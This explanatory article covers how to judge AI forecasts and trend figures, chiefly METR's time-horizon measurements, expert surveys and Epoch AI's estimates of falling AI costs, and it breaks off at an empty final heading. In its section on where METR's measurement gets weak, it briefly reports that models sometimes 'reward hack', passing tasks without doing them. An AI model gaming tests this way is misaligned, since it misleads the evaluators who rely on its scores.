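# Judging the credibility of quantitative forecasts and trend figures about AI

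## What a figure about AI can rest on

Companies, research groups and newspapers often publish numbers and charts about artificial intelligence (AI), including growth rates for what AI models can do, predicted dates for when machines will match human workers, probabilities of catastrophe, and the share of some kind of work that AI does or soon will do. Some of these figures took months of measurement and come with public data, while others are one person's answer to a question. They look much alike in print, and publishers don't have to say which kind they are presenting.

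Three figures about AI serve as examples. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months.

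The 131-day figure rests on AI models' attempts at 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. The 2047 date rests on many researchers' answers to one question with a fixed definition. The 90 percent figure rests on Amodei's own expectation. It may have been well informed, since he runs a company whose staff write code with AI, but he gave his listeners no count of code to check.

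### Six kinds of figure

A *measured trend* is a line fitted to observations collected by a stated method. The 131-day figure comes from one. Anyone who doubts it can refit the line to the data and publish a different answer.

An *extrapolation* extends a measured trend beyond the dates or values the data cover. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) extends the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. If that trend continues, models will reach tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. The best model in the note had a horizon of about five hours, so the forecast beyond that point depends on growth continuing at the long-run rate.

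A *modelled forecast* is a prediction computed from equations, some of whose inputs are measured and some guessed. The same METR note discusses the AI Futures timelines model, which computes when AI will be able to take over coding. One input, for which there is little data, is how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Changing this input alone moves the predicted arrival of the first "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050. A *sensitivity analysis* changes inputs one at a time to see which of them most affect the result, and it is often the quickest way to find out that a forecast depends mostly on a guess.

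An *elicited estimate* is a number a person gives when asked, and it records a belief rather than a measurement. The survey answers and Amodei's 90 percent are both elicited estimates. If an article repeats the 90 percent as a fact about the software industry and omits his name, readers get an *unsupported figure*, which is a number given without data, a method or a named estimator.

Last, an *illustrative chart* has a shape that its author chose rather than computed from data. A typical example shows a curve marked "AI" crossing a line marked "human level", with no unit on the vertical axis. Such a chart can explain an idea well, but readers can't take a date from it.

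A single figure can combine measurement, extrapolation and judgement. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* starts its forecast for the end of 2026 from a measured horizon of about five hours. Past doubling rates implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but the author suspected that growth had recently sped up and raised the guess to 24. A reader who saw only "24 hours" could not have told how much was extrapolation and how much was judgement. A month later, the author thought even 24 was too low.

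### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of 7 months means growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and a doubling time of 3.6 months means a factor of about 10. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a revision of a few months can make a large difference.

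Even a fairly small uncertainty in a doubling time also compounds into a large uncertainty about growth. METR's 95 percent interval around its 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days. Those bounds imply growth of about 10.6 times and 4.8 times over one year, and roughly 1,200 times and 110 times over three years.

Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances mean equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On an ordinary axis, most of the points in the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 lie close to the bottom, and the last few rise steeply. On a logarithmic axis the same points form a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend.

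Equal distances on a logarithmic chart of AI time horizons don't necessarily represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed METR's horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose with task length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the chart.

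A logarithmic axis also makes error bars look smaller. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, but the bar fills only a quarter of the height of a logarithmic axis that covers a ten-thousandfold range, about the span of METR's task lengths.

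### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval shows how far an estimate could move through sampling noise, under the method's assumptions. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Another hundred similar tasks would give a slightly different count, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 50 to 70 percent. METR gets its intervals by "bootstrapping". A program redraws tasks at random from the existing set, picking some more than once and others not at all, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and takes the range that covers the middle 95 percent of the results.

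Suppose the scoring software wrongly fails ten of those hundred tasks. Every redraw contains the faulty scores in about the same proportion, so the interval is just as narrow as before but centered on a score that is too low.

When METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fell from 8.5 minutes, with an interval of 4.0 to 16.1, to 3.6 minutes, which is below the old interval. The new estimates for the six other models for which METR printed both figures stayed within their old intervals. METR says the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones. Resampling the old tasks could not have revealed that difference.

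How much an error of method matters depends on which figure a reader wants. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, though it often rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty and found that the intervals around the horizons widened by a tolerable 14 percent. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10 percent in every variation. On a logarithmic chart, multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up without changing its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length. That could have happened if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data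 to check.

An interval in a survey can describe either sampling error or the respondents' own uncertainty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, includes both kinds. One chart shows a 95 percent confidence interval calculated by randomly resampling the respondents. Another shows 50 percent intervals for particular milestones, which reflect how unsure the respondents were. Surveying ten times as many researchers would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't make the researchers themselves any more certain.

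### Judging where a number came from

The problem is older than AI. *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) sets out a notation for the numbers that scientists give policymakers, and PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, has guidance on using it. NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment (how reliable the number is) and pedigree (how people produced it).

A figure can have little spread and still be unreliable. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, give the example of a marksman with a misaligned sight, whose shots cluster tightly but land well away from the bullseye. Scientists can calculate spread from the measurements alone, but they need experience with the equipment to judge reliability. People who work with a measurement usually have this knowledge but don't write it down, so outsiders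 who receive the number lack it and presume the number is good.

Costanza and colleagues score a pedigree from 0 to 4 on each of theory, data and how far other experts accept the result. The theory scale runs from bare assertion through simple correlation to an established theory with known causes. The data scale runs from pure guesses through educated guesses, calculated values and field data to controlled experiments. Their worked example is a 1980s prediction that the Earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 degrees in forty years. They rewrite it as 3 degrees, plus or minus 50 percent, with a pedigree of 2, 2 and 2, which is six of twelve possible points, or a grade of 0.5.

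METR's 131 days might score 1 for theory (a fitted line has no causal mechanism), 3 for data and 2 for acceptance, which also comes to 0.5. One could lower the data score to 2 because METR timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The survey's 2047 would get at most 1 for data, the score for educated guesses. The scheme also gives a product the lowest grade among its factors, which suits modelled forecasts because a careful measurement multiplied by a guess is only as reliable as the guess.

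The statistician Philip Stark coined "quantifauxcation" for the practice of assigning a number to something and then treating it as meaningful, down to its last digit, because it is quantitative. Probabilities of one-off events are among the numbers he criticizes most. A fair die's symmetry justifies saying one in six, and one can estimate a bent coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times. Nobody can rerun the next fifty years, so a probability about them can only be a degree of belief. Stark argues that such a probability describes the speaker's state of mind rather than the world.

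Stark also objects to turning categories into numbers and averaging them, as the NUSAP grade does. Costanza and colleagues saw the danger and called their grade a "simple and suggestive index, and not a measured quantity". Stark has the stronger argument, because a reader learns more from separate pedigree entries, such as "fitted line, no mechanism, measured data, experts divided", than from a grade of 0.5.

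### Opinions in numerical form

Stark takes his examples from other fields, such as earthquake prediction and climate policy, but his argument also applies to AI, where most forecasts that give a date are statements of belief. An opinion expressed as a number can still be useful. People who work with a technology every day know things that no dataset yet records, and where there are no data, decisions usually rest on a guess even if nobody states it. Stark accepts that degrees of belief may be good enough for personal decisions, such as where to put one's own money. Readers can also score a number against the outcome later, which they can't do with a phrase like "quite likely".

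Many people's forecasts are usually summarized by the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order. Suppose five people name 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200. The median is 2045 and the average is 2076. If the last person says 3000 instead, the average rises to 2236 but the median doesn't change. Researchers prefer medians for surveys because a few extreme answers have little effect on them. But a median alone doesn't show how much people disagree, which can be by centuries. For a single forecast, "median" means the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. The survey's 2047 is a median of this second kind, computed from a combined forecast.

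Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80 percent chance, about eighty should occur, so one miss proves little. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. In a place where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

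The Brier score rewards both calibration and willingness to depart from the average. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster whose "80 percent" events happen 80 percent of the time averages 0.16. Always saying "50 percent" requires no knowledge and scores 0.25. A forecaster who says "80 percent" about events that happen half the time averages 0.34, which is worse than always saying "50 percent."

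All this requires a good number of forecasts that have come due, on questions worded so clearly that the outcome can't be disputed. A forecast of a single date decades away meets neither condition. Until that date arrives, the best available substitute is the forecaster's record on nearer questions.

### Six questions for any figure

- What did someone count? For an elicited estimate the honest answer may be "opinions", in which case the exact question they put to people matters as much as the answers.
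- Who counted, or who gave the estimate, and what could that person or organisation see that others could not?
- How did they do it, and could somebody else repeat it from what they published?
- What is the spread, and does it cover sampling noise, the forecasters' own doubt, or errors in the method?
- What would change the figure? A different set of tasks moved GPT-4's horizon by more than half, and one guessed input moved an automated coder by 22 years.
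- What would show it wrong? A forecast needs resolution criteria, the wording, date and source that settle in advance whether it came true. "90 percent of code" has a date attached, but Amodei's sentence leaves open whose code, and whether a line counts as AI's when a programmer has rewritten half of it.

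## A measured trend: METR's chart of task length

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most AI benchmarks report the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. People often plot these percentages over time and can be misled by the slope. Suppose AI models improve by one level a year, from level 1 to level 5, and a model can do every task at or below its own level. A benchmark with 20 tasks at each level gives yearly scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent, which form a straight line. The same models score 5, 10, 80, 90 and 100 percent on a benchmark with 5 tasks at each of the first two levels, 70 at level 3, and 10 at each of the last two. The second chart seems to show a breakthrough in year three and a slowdown afterwards, but the designers' choice of tasks produced both.

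Unlike distances and prices, benchmark percentages have no natural unit, so a ten-point gain can be large in one part of the scale and trivial in another. METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), describes two other problems with benchmarks. Models soon score near 100 percent, which leaves better models no room to stand out, so no single benchmark can compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. Some designers also keep only the questions that the best current models fail, which biases any comparison with people.

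Kwa and colleagues measured tasks in hours of skilled human work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different kinds of task. Doubling it also has a meaning that doubling a benchmark score usually lacks.

### From human hours to a time horizon

The first version of the method used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest were software tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task was to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task was to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

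METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks. They made over 800 attempts and worked 2,529 hours. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which reduces the influence of very slow ones. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers instead estimated the time themselves.

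The models then attempt the same tasks. Each model works inside a "scaffold", which is software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR now does six runs. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly the level a skilled person reaches, so every run counts as a success or a failure.

Finally, a program fits a curve to these successes and failures:

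*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. The program finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 0.5, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The value of *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

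If a hypothetical model has *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.86, then *t*/*h* is 0.5 on a one-hour task. Since 0.5^0.86 is 0.55, the predicted success rate is 1/1.55, or 64 percent. On an eight-hour task, *t*/*h* is 4, and 4^0.86 is 3.3, so the predicted rate is 1/4.3, or 23 percent. The predicted rate is 80 percent at 24 minutes, which is the model's 80 percent time horizon. Its 50 percent horizon, *h*, is five times as long. This gap is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones.

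A model with a 50 percent success rate might complete half the tasks reliably, or every task half the time. METR's web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a mix of the two. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

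### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. In its first paper, METR found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240 days. The end points allow a rough check. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 6.3 months.

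Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single point on the chart. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an easier set of tasks would lengthen every horizon by a similar factor and leave the slope roughly unchanged.

The paper also contained a hint of faster growth, since o3 lay clearly above the trend line. It suggested that horizons might have doubled about every four months in 2024, though *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the later figures, notes that this estimate was based on only six data points.

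For version 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023 and used their old values for this estimate. For models since 2023 the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. These two trends became steeper because the estimates for older models went down while those for newer ones went up, GPT-5's by 55 percent. Part of the faster growth may therefore come from the new tasks differing slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

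METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026 and used tasks that take people far longer than those in the earlier collections. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), from the news site The Information.

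It is hard to say whether a doubling time of 3.6 months is an acceleration. Faisal writes that the original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, which would mean almost no change. The first paper's headline figure was actually seven months, and compared with that, growth seems to have become nearly twice as fast. Compared with the 89 days (2.9 months) that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024, growth seems to have slowed. The answer depends on the starting year and the set of tasks, and news reports usually omit both.

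The choice matters for forecasts. Going from a working week of 40 hours to METR's working month of 167 takes log₂(167/40) = 2.06 doublings, so the time needed is 2.06 multiplied by the doubling time:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 14 months |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 8.9 months |
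| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 6 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times | 7.4 months |

Counting from November 2026, a model with a one-month horizon would arrive around July 2027 at the newest rate and in early 2028 at the first paper's rate. An error in the starting value matters less. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, the date is one doubling time later. Kwa and colleagues expected the one-month mark between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the slower rate now gives a date just before that range, because horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend.

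All of these dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR compared the exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than either. METR didn't try fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, and small changes in the data would put the ceiling almost anywhere, so the data can't be used to predict when growth will slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent speed-up to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and argues that the pace should drop once that spending is a large share of the total.

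### Where the measurement gets weak

Fitting the curve requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes. When a model passes many of the longest tasks, the data give little indication of where its success rate falls to 50 percent, and the upper end of the interval becomes very high. This had already happened with Claude Opus 4.5, whose published estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval reaching past 20 hours. One of the paper's main authors said in METR's note on the limits of the method that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

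Version 1.1 helped by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But few of those tasks had measured human completion times, and Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, was soon too capable for them. Its estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the specific number literally. Her colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact.

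In May 2026 METR warned on its page that estimates above 16 hours were "unreliable with our current task suite". It included longer tasks in the November update to address this. They will help only if METR has good measurements of how long people take to complete them, which are slow and expensive to collect.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its "regularization", a penalty that discourages extreme values when a program fits a curve. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had been 14 hours 30 minutes in late February, but two days after the correction Cotra gave it as about 12 hours. The change is small compared with the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but large enough to alter a headline.

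Results also depend on how METR scores cheating. Models sometimes find a "reward hack", a way to get a passing score without doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR may rescore them. Stricter review would mainly lower the horizons of models that cheat often. The scaffold has some influence too. When METR moved from its own testing software to a British government institute's software and kept the tasks unchanged, the estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. All the new values lay within the intervals around the old estimates.

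The largest differences are between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating computers through their screens, often with less reliable data. Growth looked similar in many of them, but the lengths of the horizons differed widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at reading the screen. A two-hour horizon in software would correspond to between one and three minutes in visual computer use.

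For the November 2026 update, METR also tried tasks that require judgment, which a program can't easily mark. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did improve at test design, reaching a grade of "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades aren't measured in hours, so they can't be used to compute a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

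### Common misreadings

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, has said that people are "reading too much into the graph", in a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes. METR's own explanations deal with most of the mistakes:

- A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work for two hours on its own. The two hours are a person's time, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they can do.
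- The horizon isn't the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way. The invented model above would pass almost a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail about a tenth of ten-minute ones.
- It doesn't cover all intellectual work. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, objected that people on social media applied the result to tasks in general, which the paper never did.
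- The hours are those of a newcomer. METR compares its testers to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knows it well would often be much faster.
- A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.
- A model 10 percent above the previous best may be no better, given intervals that run to a factor of two or more in each direction.
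- Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI takes over. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take longer to repair.

### Disputes over the tasks

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which represent ways that hard real tasks differ from test tasks. Examples are whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes during the work. No model passed more than 30 percent of the messier half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have made this its main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do, and that the paper would then have had far less impact.

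METR replies that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and the cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This is a good defence of the trend's slope but not of its level, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. In later work, its staff found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test that checks only part of it.

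There is also reason to expect clean tasks to overstate AI's abilities, because companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can score. METR admits in its note that to avoid overestimating real-world performance completely, it would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for their own training, which is hard. METR also mentions a possible bias from mostly building tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two.

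A more recent objection concerns the slope as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI's performance on their own staff's work. At 80 percent success, the horizons he derived from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, he put the derived horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures only about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than implied by METR's trend or by *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that uses METR's chart. If he is right about growth, METR's usual defence fails.

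Naam's figures have weaknesses too. He converted the horizons on METR's side of the comparison from an index that combines many benchmarks. METR didn't measure them, and he acknowledges critics who say the index may be a poor choice. Others told him that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which matters a great deal at an 80 percent threshold. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible because of a missing file or an unclear request, a model must pass 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Its 80 percent horizon then falls to very short tasks, even if it is quite capable on long ones.

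The OpenAI report that Naam draws on fits this explanation. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The October figure suggests a 50 percent horizon of around two hours, about ten times Naam's 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes. In METR's first paper, the 50 percent horizon was four to six times the 80 percent one. The rise since March also shows fast improvement on real work. But two hours is still far below a working week, so Naam's main point still holds that a horizon measured on METR's tasks greatly overstates what models can do unaided in an ordinary research job.

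Measured time horizons can also understate what AI agents can do on precisely specified software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes agents that had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). The results were imperfect, but the same work would take a person weeks or months. A naive reading of the agents' measured horizons would have ruled out projects of that length.

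### Disputes over the testers and the threshold

An hour is a better unit than a percentage point, but how many hours a task takes depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that METR's method would rate at two hours might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR says that testers without background knowledge are the fair comparison because the models also lack that knowledge. That is reasonable for a test, but an employer would more likely compare a model with existing staff.

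Another weakness is that METR drops failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Outside the shortest tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, so dropping the attempt makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that including failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR argues that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The correction changes the doubling time very little.

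Some errors in the human task times would change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public software, for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code would need. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators may have guessed too low for the easier tasks in particular, which would shorten the horizons of early models but not later ones and make the trend line too steep. METR's own collection could have a similar fault among its long tasks, because most of their times are estimates. Tom Cunningham, also of METR, has pointed out that a consistent error in those estimates would distort the acceleration METR reported for 2025.

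Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that models fail at some spatial puzzles that are easy for people, and quickly finish other work that would take a person a very long time. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance jobs, their success rate had no relation to the price of a job, which should reflect the hours it takes. The METR author who reports this still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian, who found the long flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, recommend reading any horizon alongside plots of how closely difficulty follows human time, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

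One contributor to the discussion around *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, another post in Marcus's newsletter, makes a more practical complaint about the 50 percent threshold. The contributor observes that a model that succeeds half the time is transformative for a researcher who checks every result and discards the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers and needs a success rate somewhere between 95 and 99.9 percent.

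METR accepts that some work needs 98 percent reliability or more. The 80 percent horizon doubles at nearly the same rate, every 204 days against 207 in the first paper, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. The similar rates give this only limited support, because one curve with two adjustable values produces both horizons, and METR concedes that they aren't fully independent. METR also says that nobody could measure a 99 percent horizon with the present tasks. That would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of length, almost all of them free of faults. If 2 percent of tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. The trend at such high reliability is therefore METR's expectation and hasn't been measured.

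### What outsiders could check

METR publishes its analysis code and its data on the models' runs, gives an interval with each estimate, and keeps a dated list of changes that includes the March error. Most of the criticism relies on this published material. Transformer based its objection about messy tasks on a chart in METR's paper, and Nguyen and Fithian, like ErnestScribbler, could replace one assumption at a time and see which results changed. Nobody can test METR's November 2026 assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic this way, because it was published with heavy redactions.

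METR's openness has gaps. It keeps some tasks private and doesn't promise to test every important model. In spring 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. ErnestScribbler has also had to ask METR for the data that would show whether METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks.

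## How fast AI gets cheaper: one trend, several rates

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7 percent a year to 900-fold a year, and both figures come from careful work with real prices. Companies charge for the use of a model by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long, and they publish their prices, which should make the price of AI easier to track than its abilities.

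*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, released this widely repeated estimate in September 2026.

### How Epoch AI gets 13-fold a year

Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks at different dates over three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. The benchmark and score stay fixed, but the model, the length of its reasoning and the number of tokens it may use can change between dates. The result is a cost per question, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them.

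On average this cost fell 47 percent a quarter, which leaves about one-thirteenth of it after a year (0.53⁴ = 0.079). Costs fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) than for mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

The age of a score matters even more. Right after a model first reaches a score, the cost of matching it falls 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. The 13-fold figure averages over new and old scores, so it overstates how fast costs fall for a buyer who needs only what the best models could do two years ago.

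In their summary, Roodman and Bye say the 13-fold rate held over the past five years, but the benchmark costs cover only three. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), dates the rate from 2023. For the two years before that, Epoch AI has what the summary calls "coarser evidence".

The title's comparison with other technologies also depends on dates. Roodman and Bye write that AI's price has fallen 54 times faster than electricity's. They must be comparing halving times, since dividing AI's 13-fold annual fall by 54 would leave no fall at all. At their rate, AI's price halves every 3.2 months, and electricity's would have halved about every 15 years. But the electricity figure covers the century up to 1973, while the AI figure covers the first five years of a new product. Comparing technologies at the same age would be fairer, but early prices are often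 missing. The investment firm BOND drew a similar chart in 2025 and noted that its "Year 0" was only the first year with data.

### An example steeper than the average

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, they write, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price therefore fell 750-fold (Epoch AI says 725-fold, from unrounded prices), or more than 80-fold a year, since 750^(12/18) = 83.

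At the average rate, the price would fall 47-fold (13^1.5) in 18 months, to about 0.64 cents. The price in the example ended up 16 times lower than that. Part of the gap may come from the score's age, if 75 percent was still a recent achievement in January 2025. If the quarterly rate slows evenly from its initial value to its value two years later, a typical new score would get roughly 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months. The price in the example fell by a factor still about five times as large.

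Roodman and Bye also state the average, so nothing about this is dishonest. The economist Alex Tabarrok repeated both figures in his blog post *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). But people tend to remember examples, and a reader who remembers only the 30 cents will overestimate the yearly rate by a factor of six.

A rate computed from two points also depends heavily on their dates. Roodman and Bye say OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, but another table from Epoch AI dates it to 16 April. They probably meant the smaller o3-mini, which first appears in February 2025 in the price records Zhu (2026) assembled for *The Price of Intelligence*. If so, only the name is wrong and the rate is unaffected. If they did mean o3, the price drop took about 15 months and the yearly rate was between 170- and 200-fold.

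### Why other estimates differ

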